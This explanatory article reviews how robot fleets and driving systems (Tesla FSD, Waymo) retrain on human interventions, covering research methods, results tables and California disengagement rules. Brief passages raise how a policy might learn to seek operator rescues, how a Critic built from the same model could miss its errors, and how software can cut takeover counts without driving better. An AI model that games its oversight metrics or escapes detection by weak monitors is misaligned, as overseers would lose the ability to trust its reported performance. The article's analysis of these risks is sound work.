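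Yu and colleagues tested the system on pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each task started with 50 demonstrations and had three rounds of rollouts, with retraining after each of the first two. They measured the detector's accuracy as the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful attempts it did not flag. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, more than 20% higher than the best earlier detector's.

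As the policy improves, a growing share of a failure detector's calls to the operator are needless, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose the detector catches 95% of failures and interrupts 5% of attempts that would have succeeded. If the policy fails in 40 of 100 attempts, the operator gets 38 useful calls and 3 needless ones. If the policy fails in only 5, the operator gets about five of each.

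Yu and colleagues report a more than fourfold increase in success rate and a more than twofold reduction in intervention rate over the three rounds, relative to earlier methods such as Sirius that need full-time supervision. The higher success rate suggests that the robots needed less help, rather than just getting less. But the methods differ in who decides when to intervene, so the fall in interventions does not measure policy improvement alone. The team also reset the robot and objects to matching positions for each trial, which a workplace could not do.

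### Updating the policy while the robots work

The robot maker AgiBot was involved in the three larger studies that follow, and all of them used its two-armed robots. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SOP*, connected 10 robots to a central learner. Four robots restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, all with the same VLA. The data and updates circulate continuously:

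1. Each robot records an attempt, including any takeover, and uploads it when the attempt ends.
2. The learner adds the attempt to a shared store and keeps training on a mixture of new data and old demonstrations.
3. After every 25 training steps, the learner publishes the updated weights, a file of about 780 megabytes.
4. Each robot loads the latest version between attempts, so the policy never changes partway through one.

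The three kinds of task get equal shares of training, even if one produces more data. Within each task, the share of new data depends on recent training losses:

share of new data = exp(α · ℓ_new) / [exp(α · ℓ_new) + exp(ℓ_old)],

where ℓ_new and ℓ_old are the average losses on new and old data, and α is greater than 1 to favor new data. With α = 1.5, ℓ_new = 0.4 and ℓ_old = 0.2, for example, new data make up 60% of the training for that task. The share always stays between 20% and 80%, so the policy never trains on corrections without replay.

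The first policy was π0.5, fine-tuned on about 160 hours of data for these tasks. After three hours of online training with HG-DAgger, the policy succeeded in 94% of 200 grocery trials, 96% of 50 laundry trials and 98% of 50 box trials. The robots had practiced with about 70% of the test's grocery items during training. Pan and colleagues say the robots could fold laundry and assemble boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse, but they give no success rates for that run.

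HG-DAgger did better than RECAP in this system, especially on groceries. RECAP's value function stayed fixed while the policy changed, so this result doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is worse in general.

Online training was far more useful than additional demonstrations. For a policy trained on half of the original data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success on the grocery tasks from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online training raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, and these smaller tests used up to four robots, so the robots may have worked for about 12 hours in total, which is still far less than the 80 hours of demonstrations.

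Pan and colleagues also varied the number of robots on the grocery tasks. The last column shows the time to reach 80% success multiplied by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached the same success rate 2.4 times as fast as one, using about 65% more total robot time, though Pan and colleagues describe the speedup as approximately linear. Training may have partly limited the speedup, because the learner had less time to train on the data when four robots collected them quickly. The results show that more robots save time, but not that data from four robots are better than the same amount from one.

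Pan and colleagues do not report how much of the new data came from operators, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from takeovers and how much from the policy's own attempts.

### Learning from successes, failures and takeovers

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this system to 16 robots and eight tasks. Four robots did the grocery tasks, which were stocking shelves, moving misplaced items, stocking a freezer with a door, and stocking an open cooler. Three robots worked on each of four longer tasks, which take three to five minutes each: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail, and packing shoes into a box.

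The method, LWD, uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. It first trains offline on 652.5 hours of stored data: 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 187.9 hours in which operators deliberately explored failures. The online stage then lasts four hours and adds about 60 robot-hours of new attempts, during which operators take over when they think a correction is necessary. About half of each training batch comes from the new data. In a longer run of the same system, a finished attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

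LWD has to learn from data of very mixed quality, so its value function predicts the whole range of values that the recorded actions have in a given state. The training target for a chunk of H actions is

y = r + γ^H · Quantile_τ[V(s′)],

where r is the reward during the chunk, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the state after the chunk, and τ determines how optimistic the estimate is. Suppose seven of ten recorded actions in s′ have a value of 0.2 and the other three have a value of 0.9. The average is 0.41. With the settings for the offline stage, τ is about 0.57 and the quantile is 0.2. With the settings for the online stage, τ is about 0.87 and the quantile is 0.9. Online training therefore judges a state by its better recorded actions. If the predicted values are more spread out, τ falls and the estimate becomes more cautious.

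The policy then moves toward actions with higher estimated values:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / 2),

where π_ref is the policy cloned from demonstrations. A chunk with a value of 0.9 becomes about 1.4 times as likely, relative to one with a value of 0.2, as it was under the cloned policy. This is a small shift, but each chunk lasts one second, so a long task contains about 180 to 300 of them. Training through all the denoising steps at once would be unstable, so LWD turns the value estimate into a separate training target for each step.

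Takeovers go into the data as ordinary experience, with no penalty. If the three good actions in the example came from operators, the state gets a value of 0.9 even if the policy can't yet do what the operators did, and the steps that led there also get high values. This could make the policy depend on rescue. Wang and colleagues look only one chunk ahead during online training, partly because looking further would mix the policy's actions with the operator's. That reduces the mixing within each target, but the value of the next state can still reflect what an operator did there. They did not test whether the policy learned to seek takeovers.

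### What the 95% means

The table compares LWD's average score across tasks with those of the other methods. All the methods started from the same cloned policy or trained it further.

| Method | Newly collected robot data | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations | None | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| RECAP | About 120 hours, autonomous | 95% | 77% | 85% |
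| HG-DAgger | About 60 hours, with takeovers | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| LWD, offline stage only | None | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| LWD, both stages | About 60 hours, with takeovers | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The 95% that the paper calls an average success rate combines two kinds of score. Each grocery attempt counts as a success or a failure, while long tasks get partial credit, with 1 point for each step the robot completes cleanly, 0.5 for a step with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failed step. On an eight-step task, a robot that fails one step every time and completes the rest cleanly scores 87.5% without ever finishing the task. The 91% on long tasks could therefore correspond to a much lower rate of complete success.

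The results show only indirectly how much the interventions contributed. The online stage raised the average from 88% to 95%, but it added data from both autonomous attempts and takeovers. Wang and colleagues do not report what share of the 60 hours came from operators, and they did not train a version of LWD without takeovers.

RECAP used only autonomous attempts and HG-DAgger also used takeovers, yet both averaged 85%. RECAP did better on tea (84% to 60%), and HG-DAgger did better on packing shoes (90% to 70%). The equal averages suggest that autonomous experience can be as useful as corrections, but RECAP had twice as much new data and a different learning rule. Unlike the original HG-DAgger, this baseline also trained on successful autonomous attempts, which may have lowered its scores.

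HG-DAgger and the online stage of LWD collected similar amounts of data with takeovers, so the 10-point gap probably comes mostly from how they used their data. LWD could learn from failures, and it had also trained on 316 hours of stored attempts and deliberate failures that HG-DAgger did not use. The value function also mattered, since LWD's online average fell from 95% to 88% when Wang and colleagues replaced that function with one that estimates a single number.

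### Improving without new corrections

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources of data more clearly. They first trained policies with demonstrations and operator corrections, then stopped collecting corrections and let the fleet learn from its own attempts, a stage they call Collective Experience Learning. Each task had its own policy, based on π0, and the largest fleet ranged from 16 to 96 robots, depending on the task.

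The correction stage used HG-DAgger across many robots. It discarded the beginning of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly, and trained only on chunks that the operator controlled from start to finish.

In the second stage, the policy copies actions from the fleet's successful attempts, and its failures determine which of those actions it practices most:

1. An operator labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
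2. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending about a third of a second before the attempt ended.
3. It searches the successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, and keeps the 10 best matches.
4. It extends each match by one second in both directions and raises the training priority of the actions in it.
5. The policy trains on the successful actions, sampled according to their priority, and returns to the robots.

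If a robot fails while lowering a phone into its box, for example, the policy gets more practice with moments when another robot lowered one in correctly. The new priority of a chunk is

w_new = 0.88 · w_old + overlap,

where the overlap is the fraction of the chunk inside the matched stretches, added up over all matches. If half of a chunk lies inside one match, its priority rises by 0.5 after the usual decay. The decay lets the policy move on when old failures stop occurring.

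Chao Yu and colleagues tested each policy without help in 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any training data.

| Task | Robots in second stage | After corrections | After fleet experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |
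| Average | | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Corrections made the larger difference, raising the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. The fleet's own experience then added another 16.3 points. People controlling the robots themselves succeeded about 81% of the time on the same tasks, so corrections brought the policies roughly to the operators' level and autonomous experience took them beyond it. Strict scoring probably lowered the human result, since eight seconds without progress counted as a failure on three of the tasks.

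In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the second stage raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7% by using failures to choose what to practice. Training on successful attempts with equal priority instead lowered it to 64.2%, so copying successes does not by itself explain the gain. With only eight robots, the second stage made the policies worse at packing phones and assembling stools, perhaps because too few successful attempts matched the failures.

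Larger fleets generally did better in the second stage. With corrections, however, the benefit of adding robots leveled off for packing and charging phones, and success declined for assembling stools. Chao Yu and colleagues suggest that operators may have been unable to watch so many robots closely, but they did not test this. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data. As with SOP, the results don't show whether larger fleets benefited from the variety of robots or only from having more data.

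The study also leaves open whether more corrections would have helped. Two other methods kept using corrections in the second stage and averaged about 85% and 86%, but neither is an equal test, because one used a single robot and the other was a version of RECAP with just one round of training. The fairest comparison would give HG-DAgger the same additional robot time with enough operators.

Learning without corrections still takes a lot of human work. During one day of phone packing, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 per minute outside the lunch break. People had to label each attempt, reset the scene and watch for danger. If each reset took 30 seconds, resets alone would keep 12 people busy. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were executing the task at any moment.

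Some part of the fleet failed about every 22 minutes, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time because the system restarts each robot separately. The faults were not always independent. In one case, a computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each other. Waiting for every robot to finish before each update would have slowed the fleet much more. In a replay of the day's records, that rule produced only a third as many attempts.

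### From test sites to customers

None of these fleet studies names a site with paying customers. Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on a robot arm in a controlled setup, and the 96-robot fleet worked at a single data-collection site. The grocery tasks in SOP and LWD imitate shop work, with varied shelves and products, but neither paper reports results from an operating shop. It is still a prediction that the measured improvements would continue in customers' homes and shops.

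Companies have used remote operators to help robots for years. Fleet-DAgger (Hoque et al.) lists Amazon, Nimble and Plus One Robotics as examples. This shows that calling a person for help is practical in commercial work, but a company can do so without retraining its robots on the operators' interventions.

Physical Intelligence has come closer to showing the whole loop in a workplace. The company says policies trained with RECAP made espresso for 13 hours and assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. These demonstrations involve real work, but they don't show how a customer's robots changed over months of retraining.

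Public evidence of that kind is hard to find. A company could provide it by reporting how often its robots succeed without help, before and after each update, on a comparable mix of jobs.

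## Driving fleets and the use of driver takeovers

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person at the wheel must supervise and can override at any moment. Waymo runs driverless taxis. Both companies say they retrain their systems on difficult moments from the road, but Waymo has no driver takeovers to identify those moments, so it has to find them another way.

### From an event on the road to a new release

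A fleet of cars records far too much data to upload all of it. EVBase, summarizing a Tesla presentation from October 2025, reports that Tesla's cars generate 500 years of driving data every day and that automatic triggers pick out rare cases. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists collisions, software failures and service requests as examples of triggers, and says that the company collects video clips for "Fleet Learning" only in limited scenarios.

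Suppose a supervised car fails to slow down for a ladder sticking out of a van, and the driver steers away. In outline, a company could use the event as follows:

1. The takeover triggers the car to save and upload a short recording.
2. Engineers search the fleet's data for similar cases, such as pipes or branches reaching into the lane.
3. People or software label the recordings and select which ones to train on.
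4. The company retrains the policy on these cases together with other driving data.
5. The new policy drives through the same cases, and many older ones, in a simulator.
6. If it passes, the company releases it, often to a few cars first.

Tesla and Waymo each describe parts of this loop. If the simulator in step 5 only replays the recording, and the new policy brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind doesn't react and may drive through the braking car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore recommends simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts. The simulator also has to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, because the recording doesn't show this.

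### What Waymo trains on

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did and uses them as training data. The retrained policy drives in the simulator, where the Critic checks the fix, and Waymo releases the policy only after a safety review. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve acceptance criteria in this review before any safety-relevant software update.

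The event therefore only identifies where to look, and the training target is a generated maneuver, not what a person did with the controls. Waymo says it used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving but now has far more driverless mileage. It doesn't explain how it generates the alternative maneuvers in either of its two accounts of the loop.

This approach avoids one problem with takeovers. Waymo argues that driverless miles reveal situations that a supervising human might unconsciously smooth over, and since nobody is at the wheel, the car's logs record what the policy does alone. The Critic is the weak point. Waymo says that without a good one the policy would risk "grading its own homework", but Waymo builds the policy, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model misreads a row of traffic cones, the policy may drive through them and the Critic may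 fail to flag it. Riders and local residents also send feedback, which doesn't depend on the model and so can catch errors the Critic misses.

### What Tesla trains on

Tesla's statements are less specific. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)* reprints the release notes for a 2026 version. According to the notes, reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet improved the handling of complicated traffic lights. For small animals, Tesla focused training on harder examples and added rewards for "proactive safety".

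Reinforcement learning can use a recorded event as a situation to practice in, so the model doesn't have to copy the driver's steering. It is unclear from the notes whether takeovers helped select the examples, or whether another stage of training copies drivers' actions.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed a disappointing software version on too much training on takeovers, which implies that Tesla trained on them in some form in 2024. Takeovers have therefore at least influenced which situations Tesla trains on. It is not clear from these statements whether drivers' control actions also become training targets.

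### Why a takeover is ambiguous

A robot operator takes over to correct the robot, but a driver may take over for many reasons. For example, four drivers might take over just before the same parked truck. One has seen a child's feet under it. Another thinks the car is going too slowly and steers around the truck. A third has remembered an errand and wants to turn onto another street, and the fourth always drives this street manually. Only the first takeover is evidence of danger, and a policy that copied the third would learn to turn for no reason.

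Tesla now asks drivers directly why they took over. According to TeslaMagz, version 14.3.2 of Tesla's driving software introduced a menu with four reasons: Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Within days, Tesla replaced Other with Navigation after owners complained that the choices didn't fit many of their problems. It later moved the menu into the prompt for recording a voice memo.

WheelFront objects that drivers cannot dismiss the menu. A driver who takes over to back into a driveway and be closer to the charger still has to give a reason, and the site argues that such entries pollute the data. But if the driver honestly selects Preference, the label should help Tesla filter out the event. The bigger risk is probably that drivers who are tired of the question will press the closest button.

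Even careful drivers may choose different categories for the same takeover. A writer at Teslarati took over when the car signaled for an illegal left turn out of a parking lot, and chose Critical because the turn was dangerous. Another driver might have chosen Navigation. Both would be right, because Critical describes how serious the problem was and Navigation describes what caused it. The writer suggests labels such as "Incorrect Maneuver", which would give engineers more information about what to fix.

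### A driving function that learns from its driver

Some takeovers that have nothing to do with danger are still useful. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Porsche, treat voluntary interventions as information about what a driver likes. Their driving function controls only the car's speed. It uses a map to slow down for curves, reaches each lower speed limit exactly at the sign, and speeds up for a higher limit only after passing its sign. In an earlier study of the same function on real roads, drivers intervened mostly because they preferred a different speed, with no traffic involved.

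Schwager and colleagues decided against the obvious approach, interactive imitation learning methods such as DAgger and HG-DAgger, for two reasons. These methods perform well only if an expert intervenes consistently, which ordinary drivers can't be expected to do. They also learn one general policy, whereas drivers tend to object to the speed in a few particular curves and accept it in similar curves elsewhere.

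The team instead adjusts the planned speed at the places where the driver used a pedal:

1. Stretch the recorded intervention backward, since drivers react late. A point at distance d_i moves to d_i − α(d_n − d_i), where d_n is the end of the intervention and α = 0.5. The start moves back by at most three seconds of driving.
2. Shift the recorded speeds so that the stretched section joins the rest of the drive without a jump.
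3. Average the result with the function's own planned speed, because drivers also tend to overreact.
4. Smooth the new profile and use it as the plan for the next drive.

The method stretches an intervention backward along the road, an idea borrowed from Expert Intervention Learning. If a driver presses the gas from 100 to 160 meters, for example, the stretched intervention starts at 70 meters. The driver's action is a training target with half the weight, so if the function planned 70 km/h and the driver sped up to 80, the next plan is about 75. If the driver speeds up to 80 again, the plan after that is 77.5.

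The 43 participants, 14 women and 29 men, all regularly used driver assistance. They drove a winding 4.5 km country road in a simulator on a moving platform. Each person first drove twice with the fixed function, intervening as they liked, and once without intervening, then filled in two questionnaires. They did the same with the adaptive function, which had already learned from their second drive. Nobody told them how the two functions differed, but they knew both adjusted to drivers in some way. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 (best) and the intervention rate as a share of driving time.

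| Measure | Fixed function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speed | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Intervention rate, pedals | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Intervention rate, set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Intervention rate, either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 participants rated the adaptive function's speed higher. The fall in set-speed interventions is partly a result of how the team counted them. If a driver wanted to go 5 km/h faster, the fixed function reset this offset after every drive, so all the time driven with it counted as intervention again. The adaptive function saved the offset, and the team did not count time driven with a saved offset. The pedal figures are better evidence that the adjusted speeds suited people.

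Everyone also drove with the fixed function first, because the adaptive one needed data from those drives. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice with the road and the simulator. The study didn't compare the adaptive function with simply replaying the driver's speeds, so it doesn't show how much the averaging and stretching helped.

Six participants gave the adaptive function a lower general rating. Several said their main reason was that the car gave no explanation for its behavior, for instance when it drove faster than the displayed speed because of an earlier intervention. The function also learned from accidental inputs, which people found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats at the same place. This would exclude an intervention made because the driver remembered an errand,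 but the function would still learn a habit that the driver repeats.

### Why takeover counts say little about progress

Because drivers take over for so many reasons, the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how well a car drives. The route alone can change the number a great deal. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 600 miles on highways and one per 100 miles in cities. If half of its miles are on highways, it averages 171 miles per takeover. If 90% are, it averages 400 with the same software. A nervous driver will also take over more often than a relaxed one.

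Software can also lower the count without driving any better. According to Tesla's notes for version 14.3.2, the system now keeps control through temporary faults and recovers by itself, "reducing unnecessary disengagements". This may well be an improvement, but it changes when the system gives up control rather than how it drives in traffic.

The figures that Musk praised in January 2025 show how unstable such counts can be. They came from the FSD Community Tracker, to which drivers report their own trips. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) called it the most reliable public data on Tesla's system. An earlier report by Fortune (2025) cites tracker figures of 724 highway miles per critical intervention for version 13.2, 8.5 times the 85 miles for the 12.5 versions.

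By February, the tracker's mileage for version 13 had almost doubled, and Electrek (2025) reported that the highway figure had fallen from 723 to 624. The tracker also measures miles between necessary disengagements, which averaged 183 for the 12.5 versions and 489 for version 13. This was a 2.7-times improvement, less than the five to six times Tesla had promised.

The fall from 723 to 624 miles per disengagement is probably due to chance. The first figure came from a sample of 8,000 miles. Even if all of those were on highways, the sample would include only about 11 disengagements, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 400 and 1,450 miles.

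### California's disengagement reports

Official counts also have problems. Since 2014, California has required companies that test autonomous cars on its public roads to report disengagements every year. The former rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases in which the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Whether safety required it is a matter of judgment, so one company might report a cautious takeover that another would leave out. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since described the old requirement more broadly, stating in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

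California's latest disengagement reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they exclude cars operating under deployment permits. A car's disengagements are therefore no longer counted once a company moves it from testing to a deployed service. The reports also exclude systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, such as Tesla's supervised FSD.

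The amount of testing also varies a lot between periods. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4.5 million miles for the previous period, about half the total in the periods before and after it.

The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people use them that way. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used them to criticize the robotaxi company Nuro, whose disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025. Nuro drove 157,561 miles in 2025, so it averaged one disengagement every 646 miles. The rise alone is weak evidence that Nuro's system got worse, because the company may have driven more miles or tested in harder places.

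On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that remove disengagement reporting, which the DMV says "did not provide meaningful safety insights", so these reports may be among the last. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages.

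Under the new reporting system, a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated system from driving reliably. Companies also have to report immobilized cars, hard braking and miles traveled. The version proposed in February defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second, with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

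A braking threshold is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on how nervous the test driver is. But when the software is working normally and makes a poor decision, the resulting takeover may no longer appear in public records. A company retraining its policy would learn a lot from those takeovers.

### Releases that got worse

Tesla linked worse driving in version 12.4 of FSD, from 2024, partly to training on takeovers. autoevolution's *Tesla FSD V12.4.1 Doesn't Live up to the Hype* reports that early testers complained of hesitation, braking for no reason and random lane changes, and that some thought the build was not ready to replace version 12.3.6. Musk then said the next build, 12.4.2, needed fewer interventions but drove less smoothly. autoevolution quotes him as saying that part of the problem was "too much training on interventions and not enough on normal driving".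 According to Electrek, Tesla decided against a wide release of 12.4 after problems in internal and limited external testing.

Musk's explanation fits the robot experiments in which policies lost skills after training on a narrow set of corrections. The case also shows that intervention counts can mislead, since interventions fell while the driving got rougher. However, Musk said the training balance was only part of the issue, and Tesla published no experiment to support him. InsideEVs criticizes a video reviewer for repeating the explanation without questioning it. Tesla also held this version back from most customers, which is different from a recall or returning the whole fleet to an older version.

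The evidence about version 14.3.2 is weaker. Shortly after its release, services that track Tesla's updates found it on less than 1% of the fleet. Tesla Oracle says Tesla had halted the wide release to fix bugs and regressions, but it cites no statement from the company. Tesla could just as well have kept the first release small out of ordinary caution.

Waymo's most serious recent setback came in November 2026, when California's DMV banned its cars from state freeways and called them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the cars had driven through construction zones. The weakness may have been there all along and may have come to light only as the cars met more roadworks, so the incidents don't show that an update made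 them worse.

### What outsiders can check

People outside the companies can see when a release reaches cars, read its notes and report how it drives. They can also use the records companies must file with regulators, including crash reports. Waymo says its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and outsiders can use crash records to examine that claim. Tesla's record of interventions is harder to examine because, as Electrek complains, the company has refused to publish it.

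Almost everything known about the retraining comes from company statements. Outsiders can't see which takeovers entered the training data, how heavily the company weighted them or what the policy would have done without them. Comparing two releases doesn't isolate the effect of the takeovers, because companies change several things at once. In version 14.3, for example, Tesla upgraded the reinforcement learning and the network that interprets camera images, and also rewrote some software, which it says cut reaction time by 20%.
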